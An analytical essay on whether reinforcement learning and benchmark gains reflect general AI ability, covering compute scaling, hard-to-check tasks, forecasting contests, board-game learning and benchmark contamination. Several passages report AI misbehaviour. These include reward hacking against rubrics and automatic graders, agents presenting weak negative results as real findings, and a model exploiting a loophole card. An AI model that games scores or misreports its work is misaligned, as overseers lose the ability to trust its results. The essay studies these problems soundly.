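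The skeptic's claim that reinforcement learning can't raise underlying ability was therefore too strong, but the method usually builds on ability that earlier training provides. The steady climb to harder problems that the believer expected can work if the model occasionally solves problems at the next level, or if someone can find a way to reward partial progress. If the difficulty jumps too far and only full solutions are rewarded, the model has nothing to learn from.

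### The mathematics of 2026

Models trained this way have since produced new mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made at least some progress on roughly 9 per cent. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct.

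These results show that language models can help produce proofs that nobody had written down, but they don't show which stage of training made this possible. The models went through pretraining and later training, and outsiders can't see what their pretraining data contained. Alpöge also guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. No company has published the test needed to separate these causes, which is to give the base model the same problems and proof checker, with a comparable amount of compute, and count how many problems it solves.

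The distinction also matters less for long proofs. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It completes the whole proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99 per cent, the model completes the proof 37 per cent of the time. For a proof with 500 steps, the base model would need about 10²³ attempts, while the trained model would need about 150. If k could be unlimited, pass@k would show no new ability, yet only the trained model would ever finish the proof. (This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nothing catches them along the way.)

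### What each gain costs

Even if reinforcement learning can add ability, it may require too much compute to produce much progress. Toby Ord made this argument in October 2025 using charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Using about 100 times as much compute per answer raised accuracy on AIME from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while using about 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from roughly 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axes, so Ord inferred the multiples from the spacing.

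Ord found that later models roughly fitted the same pattern, in which ten times as much reinforcement learning helped about as much as letting a model write three times as many tokens. He also estimated that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much compute to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which had required about 100 times as much pretraining compute. The million-fold figure combines several rough estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

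At first, reinforcement learning delivered gains for little extra compute because it started from such a small base. A tenfold increase adds only about 9 per cent to total training compute if reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much as pretraining, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it uses the same amount. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had matched pretraining compute by July 2025. Ord therefore expected the gains available for little extra compute to end soon.

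Capability scores kept rising in 2026, but this doesn't refute Ord's estimate of how much compute reinforcement learning needs on its own, because pretraining also improved. He had assumed that pretraining had stalled, and the loss of OpenAI's base models then began to fall quickly. A better base model also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. If its success rate on a set of problems rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, training needs about a hundredth as many attempts to find each success. A trend that holds one kind of training fixed may therefore understate what a developer can achieve by improving both.

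Ord argues that reinforcement learning takes so much compute partly because a model learns little from each attempt. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information on average, reaching that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1 per cent success rate, the average is 0.08 bits. R1-Zero could write tens of thousands of tokens to receive one reward, whereas in pretraining a model learns the right answer at every token.

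R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training, so its rewards for correctness contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Training with so little information raised AIME accuracy from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, which fits the view that it mostly selected among methods the base model already had.

However, the one-bit limit applies to the reward, not to every form of reinforcement learning. AlphaZero also received only a win, draw or loss at the end of each game, but it learned from its search at every move. Partial credit and checks on individual steps can likewise give a language model more information per answer. Some bits are also more useful than others, because much of what a model learns from an ordinary web page concerns wording, while a reward shows whether the reasoning led to the right result.

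Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied the scaling more directly in 2025, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip). They found that success on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after training with compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If the rate starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent and B is 1, the model reaches 40 per cent at C_mid. Ten times as much compute raises the rate to 56 per cent, but another tenfold increase raises it only to 59.6 per cent.

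Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of training runs, and these predicted the later part well, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Many changes to the training method affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling itself. Ord's straight lines are compatible with these results because the middle of an S-curve looks nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale.

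Success rates level off partly because they can't go above 100 per cent. A ceiling well below that is a real limit, but it applies only to a particular model, training method and set of problems. Developers can switch to harder problems once a model has mastered the old ones. They can also start from a larger base model, since larger models had higher ceilings in these experiments. A shortage of good text would make better base models harder to train, so it could still hold back a company that relied mainly on reinforcement learning.

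## Tasks whose results no program can check

Reinforcement learning has worked best on mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer within seconds. Most paid work can't be checked this way. No program can determine whether a legal strategy was wise, or whether a research question deserved a year of someone's time. If models can't learn to do this kind of work well, scaling could stop short of transformative capability, even though AI has already proved famous theorems.

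### Fast, slow and disputed feedback

How well a model can practise a task depends on how soon the result arrives and on whether people agree about it.

| Feedback | Examples | Main difficulty for training |
|---|---|---|
| Instant and exact | Formal proofs, code with tests | Finding enough good problems |
| Exact but slow | Forecasts, experiments, business results | Waiting, and telling skill from luck |
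| Disputed | Strategy, writing, choice of research question | Experts disagree about what is good |

Slow feedback is a serious obstacle because each step of training builds on the one before. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. If each step required a three-month wait for a sales figure, the same training would take 2,600 years. Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by having the model forecast events that have already happened. A model whose training text ends in 2024 can forecast the events of 2025 and be graded immediately, as long as nothing it reads reveals the answers.

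Luck makes slow feedback even harder to learn from. Suppose one style of sales email gets replies from 5 per cent of customers and a better style gets 6 per cent. A company would need to send about 8,000 emails of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It can send that many emails, but it can't carry out thousands of mergers to compare two ways of doing them.

Experts' grades are noisy on tasks where people dispute what counts as good work. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Training a model to get papers accepted would therefore partly reward the model for luck.

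Many tasks, including programming, fit more than one row of the table. Software can pass every test and still be so badly designed that the next programmer struggles to change it. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench submissions that automatic graders accept. A program can check instantly and exactly whether code runs, but the problems caused by a bad design may take years to appear, and programmers disagree about what good design is.

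Even proofs have aspects that are open to dispute. First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, asks its referees to mark correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*Third Batch*, 2026). In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI says that it can be clear what would count as solving a problem even when the work takes a year. What to do on the first day is then an open-ended question. It makes more sense to sort the parts of a job by the feedback available for each than to sort whole jobs.

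### The argument from practice

Tom Reed's essay is about what happens if AI takes over AI research. Many people expect such a system to become superhuman at everything else soon afterwards, without leaving the data centre. Reed thinks it won't, for these reasons:

1. A model gets good at most tasks only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
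3. Better sample efficiency, which means learning more from each example, can't fix this, because for most tasks the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't supply it.
5. The data will therefore come only from using models throughout the economy.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep raising its scores on internal tests without getting much better at anything outside them.

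Reed's evidence for the first premise is how uneven models' abilities are. A model can outscore good law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. He also cites how companies now add skills to models. Mechanize, which sells training environments, describes each one as a week of an engineer's work to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed argues that if reinforcement learning generalised well, nobody would need to fix failures one at a time.

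The main objection is that skills transfer. A model that learns on mathematics to check its work and drop a failed approach may do the same when it works on a contract. Pachocki says there is "definite transfer" from mathematical reasoning to AI research, and notes that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians. But those people might have been good at research without that training, and he gives no measurements. Epoch AI warned in April that the speed-up it had found in AI progress came mostly from mathematics and programming, and might not extend to work that is harder to check. A clean test would be to train one of two copies of a model on checkable tasks, then compare both on legal work.

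Reed says that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. He compares training a model on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is the main exception, because public repositories contain the work itself.

This premise is weaker than it sounds, because companies hold enormous private records of work in their emails, spreadsheets and support tickets. But AI companies would have to buy those records or persuade customers to share them. Reed partly concedes this. He mentions marketing, communications and some legal work as further exceptions, since an AI company does these jobs itself and can learn from its own staff.

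**Sample efficiency.** Reed argues that even a huge gain in sample efficiency is useless if there is no relevant data. But new employees also start with no experience of the job, and many are competent within months. A model that learned as quickly could start with whatever transfers from other work and learn the rest in its first weeks. It would still need contact with the real world, as Reed says, but far less of it. He replies that nobody could develop such a learning method in a data centre without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Unfamiliar games may be a partial substitute for those problems.

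**Simulation.** Reed gives two reasons for the fourth premise. The first is that a laboratory can't tell whether a simulation is teaching the right thing without access to the real task. A test of the ability to become president, for example, would measure only what its designers believed about elections. The second, an economic argument that Reed associates with Friedrich Hayek, is that nobody knows how much people will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so there is no hidden dataset for a simulator to copy.

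The second reason is strong for new products but weak for a bridge or an aircraft wing, because whether those work depends on physics. A simulation can also be useful even if parts of it are wrong. For example, pilots who train in simulators need fewer hours in the air.

If all of Reed's premises are right, AI would progress outside coding only as fast as businesses adopt it. That would be much slower than many people in the industry expect, but not a permanent stall. One reader of the essay objected that companies will start with easy industries, such as online software, and that data from those may be enough for models to generalise further.

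### The "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite an experiment they ran with Peter Kirgis and others that summer.

The experiment used two research papers that were under review at NeurIPS and not yet public. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 in model credits and separate credits for specialised chips. The original researchers then marked the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

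The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 1 and 2 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credits unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

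Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues tried to limit the second problem by releasing their materials so that other experts could judge for themselves. The experiment also can't show that the gap is growing, because that would take measurements at two dates. Stronger models have come out since the experiment.

Tests of office work show similar limits. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that six models had attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and could not yet replace its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models with the highest general capability scores still fell short of the standard for an employee. Nobody seems to have measured whether the gap between models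 and employees is widening.

### What could replace a checker

**Model judges with rubrics.** An expert writes a list of criteria with points for each, another model marks the answer against the list, and the total becomes the reward. The list replaces one disputed judgment with many smaller ones that are easier to agree on. HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria that 262 doctors wrote for 5,000 conversations.

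When training on rubric scores fails, the usual cause is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives three points for naming the most relevant case. A memo that lists 20 cases, including the right one, gets the same three points as a memo that explains why that case matters. The developer can add a criterion against long lists, but the model may then find another gap. A rubric also can't give points for a good idea that its writer never thought of.

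Checks by ordinary programs have gaps too. Researchers at Berkeley got near-perfect scores on eight major tests of AI agents without solving a single task, according to Awesome Agents' *Benchmarks broken, AI finds zero-days at scale*. The researchers were looking for those gaps, but training can also lead a model to exploit them, because it reinforces whatever raises the score.

In the shadow evaluations, the agents regularly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which were fairly good judges. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on with the same research. Training against such a reviewer might teach a model to do better research, or it might only teach it which caveats earn a better review.

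Companies can pay professionals to write problems, example answers and grading rubrics. The cost may be manageable. If 1,000 occupations each had 100 failures to fix, and each fix took a week, fixing them all would take about 2,000 working years. At $500,000 a year, that work would cost about $1 billion. According to Epoch AI, AI companies already put billions of dollars' worth of data into training.

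Data bought from experts has limits besides its cost. Experts do many things by habit and leave them out when they write down their methods. An expert's answer shows the approach that worked, so a language model that imitates it learns little about recovering from mistakes the expert didn't make. If jobs change as AI takes over parts of them, some of the purchased data will go out of date.

A developer can simulate an office, with working email, files and invented colleagues, and check the result at the end, for example whether an invoice went to the right customer. Doubao's *EdgeBench* (2026) has tasks of this general type that run for at least 12 hours, with feedback meant to approximate real practice. Simulation works well for the parts of a job that leave a definite result. The invented colleagues are less reliable because their designers chose their goals, so a model that becomes excellent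 at persuading them may have learned only how these characters respond, rather than how real people do.

**Learning from deployment.** Reed favours this remedy because customers have real preferences. It brings back the problems of delay and luck, and adds that of working out which of a thousand actions caused the result. Customers may also refuse to share their records, or may reward the wrong thing, for example by preferring an adviser who agrees with them.

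Safety is another reason for caution. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it would no longer train its models on the live internet because of "significant risks". A company with that policy can still train its models on stored records of real-world events, but they can't practise on live websites.

Reed concludes that organisations with detailed records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise, and that AI companies may decide to run whole businesses themselves to get the data. Pachocki is more optimistic about training. He says OpenAI has seen encouraging signs that reinforcement learning can scale in general domains, and he thinks the main challenge is teaching models to judge partial progress.

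### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of slow feedback because it requires judgment, yet the answer to every question eventually becomes known. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores against the professionals as −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would arise by chance more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of ten good bots.

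People and bots compete on one leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. In August, de Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thought they were close. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places when the cup ended in September, which was the first time an AI had won it.

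Another comparison, with superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accuracy), is more open to dispute. In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that those forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update. It also suggested that GPT-4.5 may have copied the market prices it had seen, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

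Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. It described a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market, but relied heavily on market prices. Human superforecasters beat the market. Good Judgment also pointed to Metaculus, where professionals had led "by a large margin". That contest has up-to-date human forecasts, and the margin has since almost disappeared.

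These results are evidence that models can get good at some tasks without instant feedback. They also give some support to the idea that skills learned on one kind of task transfer to others. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary leading model with a scaffold, a program that guides it through a long research process. Most of the skill apparently comes from the general model.

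Forecasting is easier to practise than most slow tasks, though, because archives hold many past questions with known answers, and a company can use them without waiting. The questions also tend to be short-term. In the spring contest, Metaculus scored 297 questions that would be settled between January and May. A manager choosing a ten-year strategy has no such archive and never finds out what the rejected options would have earned.

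### Learning an unfamiliar game

EBR-bench tests whether models can learn a task while doing it. Models play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorised it. Each playthrough has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. In the standard version a model plays ten times, and its score is the better of the last two. The model can take notes between games, but its parameters don't change.

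The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), supported the pessimists. In July, the models' scores did not improve with repeated play and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. The models kept choosing similar decks instead of exploring, and they took on more than three times as much fatigue, the game's form of damage, as an expert. A detailed strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

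By October, that had changed. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The play was legal, and the best human player had used the same card, so it wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense. But it bypassed much of the planning the test was meant to measure, and Epoch AI banned the card.

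A model can score high because it was good at the start, so Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning separately. It compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two and has to do its best immediately. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

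The comparison with people is rough. Only 13 people completed the human test, and Epoch AI measured their learning by comparing their first two games with their last two. The participants knew the early games didn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger. The auditors thought the test might also understate what models can learn, because of how it handles the models' notes and memory.

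Other tests suggest that fast learning isn't confined to this game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra solved levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* describes CL-Bench, which measures learning from experience in six areas, including software and disease forecasting. Keeping past experience in the model's context worked better there than special memory products.

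This is the strongest evidence against Reed's third premise, since in only a few months models went from learning almost nothing in ten games to learning nearly as much as people. A model that can learn this much from so few attempts at work would need far less purchased or simulated practice. But a board game gives an undisputed score within hours, while a lawyer may wait years for the results of ten cases and still not know which decisions won or lost them.

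## Whether benchmark gains measure general ability

Most evidence of AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The skeptic in *Will scaling work?* doubted that higher scores meant more general ability. A model's improvement at an obscure board game over ten attempts is more direct evidence, because the model can't simply have looked up what it learned.

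General ability is ability that carries over to tasks unlike those in a model's training. It differs from breadth of knowledge, because a model that has read about 57 subjects can pass exams in all of them and still get stuck on a new kind of problem in any one. Memorisation is narrower still. The skeptic's example was a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. General ability also differs from reliability over long tasks. A chess program can play hundreds of moves without a blunder but do nothing else, and a person who can pick up almost any new task may still make a slip every hour.

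### The tests of 2023

The skeptic argued that MMLU, BIG-bench (a large collection of varied tasks) and HumanEval (short programming problems) rewarded recall, and that models already matched the average person on them. SWE-bench and ARC (a set of abstract puzzles) required sustained or unfamiliar problem-solving, and the skeptic said models "aren't even in the running" on these. The main evidence was GPT-4's score of 1.7 per cent on SWE-bench.

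Models have since nearly solved the tests that the skeptic considered meaningful. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog that cites an independent check. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5 per cent on the original ARC test.

Researchers wrote harder tests, and models soon did well on most of those too. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many disciplines. ARC-AGI-3 has models play unfamiliar games without instructions. When it launched in 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to R&D World.

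| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 4.8% (2023) | 95.0% (June 2026, Verified subset) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, revised version) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026, with tools) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (September 2026) |

The early FrontierMath figure comes from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The early score on Humanity's Last Exam comes from the paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the benchmark, and the later one is Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2. None of the rows is a perfect comparison. For example, SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that people had checked, whereas the original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks. But no such difference could explain a rise from 5 per cent to 97.6 per cent.

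The skeptic was therefore wrong about how high models could score. It is harder to determine what the scores measure, since SWE-bench might have been a good test of sustained work in 2023 but a poor one by 2026.

### From loss to test scores

A scaling law predicts loss, and nobody buys a model for its loss. To predict a test score, researchers usually work in two steps. They estimate the loss that a given amount of compute will produce, then estimate the score from the loss. A common formula for the second step is

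y = a·e^(cL) + b

Here y is the score, L is the loss, and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the evidence for a link between loss and score, and cites a finding that models trained on the same data with equal loss have about equal ability, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This applies to pretraining, but reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's scores while its base model's loss stays the same, as happened with GPT-4o and o3.

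Even when the link holds, a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in a score. This can happen when a model has to get every step of a task right and its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the others.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

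The loss per step (the negative logarithm of the success rate) falls from 0.22 to 0.11, 0.05 and 0.01, with no jump. Someone who saw only the 50-step scores would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly after the success rate per step passed 90 per cent.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) popularized the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have and small ones lack, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models. If such abilities were common, a smooth loss curve would be little help in predicting what the next model could do.

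Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities usually seemed to emerge suddenly because of how they were scored. On BIG-bench, more than 92 per cent of the claimed cases used one of two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the whole answer matched exactly, and the other only if the model gave the correct option the highest probability. Either rule can make a steady improvement show up as a jump in the score.

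Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact matches counted as correct, the larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly. When the researchers instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. With a larger set of questions, they also found that the small models did better than chance, although these models had scored zero on a shorter test. They also deliberately produced "emergence" in image networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

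Scoring doesn't explain every case, though. The 2022 paper had already found that jumps remained on three BIG-bench tasks when answers could earn partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and a similar exam called C-Eval. It measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually, and found little improvement until the loss fell below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the "emergence score" used to identify jumps. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get an emergence score of 8.5, far below the cut-off of 100, although most people would call the last step a jump.

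A sudden jump in scores can be real for the model's users even when the scoring rule causes it. A client who needs a working program gets no value from one that a few wrong tokens have broken. Schaeffer's useful point is that partial scores can help predict the jump, because they start to rise while the pass rate is still near zero.

### When scores don't follow loss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how often the link between loss and scores holds for individual tests. Scores followed the loss smoothly and predictably on 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent. On the rest, scores jumped, rose and then dropped, got worse as the loss fell, or were too noisy to show any pattern.

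Small experimental choices also changed the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The text used to measure the loss mattered too. When Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets on a sentence-completion test, the datasets looked equally good if they measured loss on web text, but one seemed much better if they measured it on computer code.

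These experiments used fairly small models, and in one of the two sets none had more than a billion parameters. Some tests may have been too hard for models this small to show a trend, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make predictions more reliable. Some scores are already predictable, as when OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval from much smaller models, although it noted that some other abilities were still hard to predict. An average over many tests should be steadier because some of the irregularities cancel out.

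### How Epoch AI combines the tests

Individual benchmarks also wear out. Epoch AI says that models tend to saturate them within one to three years, so a test that separated the models of 2023 can't separate those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins old and new tests into a single scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α(C − D) is 1, it should score 73 per cent, and if it is 2, 88 per cent. Epoch AI's program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

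Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4, which scores about 126, got 92 per cent on primary-school mathematics problems and 1 per cent on a practice version of the AIME competition. GPT-5 got 87 per cent on the same AIME test and 25 per cent on the easier tiers of FrontierMath.

Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025, while the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026. The rate depends on the dates and models chosen, and a figure of 16.6 is also used. Epoch AI treated every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so it was comparing two periods as much as two kinds of model, and anything else that changed in late 2024 would also affect the difference.

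### A scale without a natural unit

Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and says its absolute values are meaningless. But it claims that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a steeper slope means faster progress. Critics object that nothing outside the formula supports these claims.

Using the S-curve means assuming that, on every benchmark, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent reflects the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but put different distances between the models. The models' order and the broad trend would hardly change, but we can't tell from the order whether one advance was twice as large as another.

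METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When the ECI was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 ECI points a year means the time horizon grows about sevenfold each year. The same models therefore improve linearly on the ECI and exponentially on the time horizon, and neither is the true shape of AI progress.

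The tests also change with the models, which may be a bigger problem than the curve. Benchmark designers want to tell the current leaders apart, so after reasoning models arrived they wrote many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that developers were training. Some of the speed-up since 2024 could therefore come from a shift in what the index measures. The slope α can correct for tests that separate models more sharply, but only if every test follows the same S-curve.

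Only one of the four measures in Epoch AI's April report, the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. That fits the critics' explanation, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change in pace.

### Is there one general ability?

The index is based on the assumption that a single number can describe most of a model's ability. Researchers can check this with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Psychologists developed it to study human intelligence.

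In 2023 David Ilić applied factor analysis to the scores of 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. That year Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

A strong common factor in benchmark scores is easy to find when the models range from tiny to enormous. Larger models trained on more text do better on nearly everything, even if the skills have little to do with one another. Similarly, height, vocabulary and running speed are correlated among children aged 3 to 15 because all three increase with age, even though no single ability produces them.

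Differences are easier to see among the leading models, which have all had huge training runs. In OpenAI's own comparison, Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, with 97.6 per cent to 87.8, but lost on Humanity's Last Exam, with 57.2 per cent to 65.0. Factor analysis also describes only the tests that go into it, so even a single factor that perfectly explained the scores on 40 computer-based benchmarks wouldn't show that a model could manage a building site.

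### What inflates a score

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, because the model can then succeed from memory. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value partly because of contamination. It had also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Claude Fable 5's 95 per cent score on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle new software problems.

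One way to estimate how much earlier exposure to test material raises scores is to write new questions. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The flaws in the original version were old enough for models to have read about them. OpenAI built another version from flaws found between June and August 2026.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | New flaws |
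|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Contamination probably doesn't explain all of the 61- and 73-point drops, because the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. But Astra's lead looked larger on the new version, where it scored seven times as high as Sol, compared with about 1.3 times as high on the old one. So an outdated test can overstate models' ability while understating how much they have improved.

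Contamination doesn't affect all models equally. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* recounts an exchange about work by the data company Scale AI on GSM8K, a test of primary-school mathematics. Many models had overfitted to the test, but correcting for this did not lower the leading models' scores.

A developer can raise benchmark scores without training on the test questions, by choosing training text that resembles them. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selecting web pages that resembled questions from ten benchmarks more than halved the compute needed for a given score, but the models lost some broader ability. When the researchers instead matched pages to 39 other benchmarks, the models stayed competitive on the original ten. Targeting a wide variety of tests apparently produced skills that carried over to other tests.

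Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can mark, which leaves out much open-ended work. Using a model as the judge widens the choice of tasks but can distort the scores. For its Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, the Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until its pass rate on older models matched that of human judges, at about 3 per cent. On newer models, the AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.3 and 8.3 per cent.

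The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It misjudged the newest models partly because checking their work takes skills that AI agents lack. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to see its flaws.

Benchmark scores depend partly on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up, which let it carry forward notes it chose. With OpenAI's set-up, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9 per cent, according to ARC Prize. Both results are legitimate, but the 37-point difference is as large as many of the gains people attribute to a new model.

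### Paid freelance work

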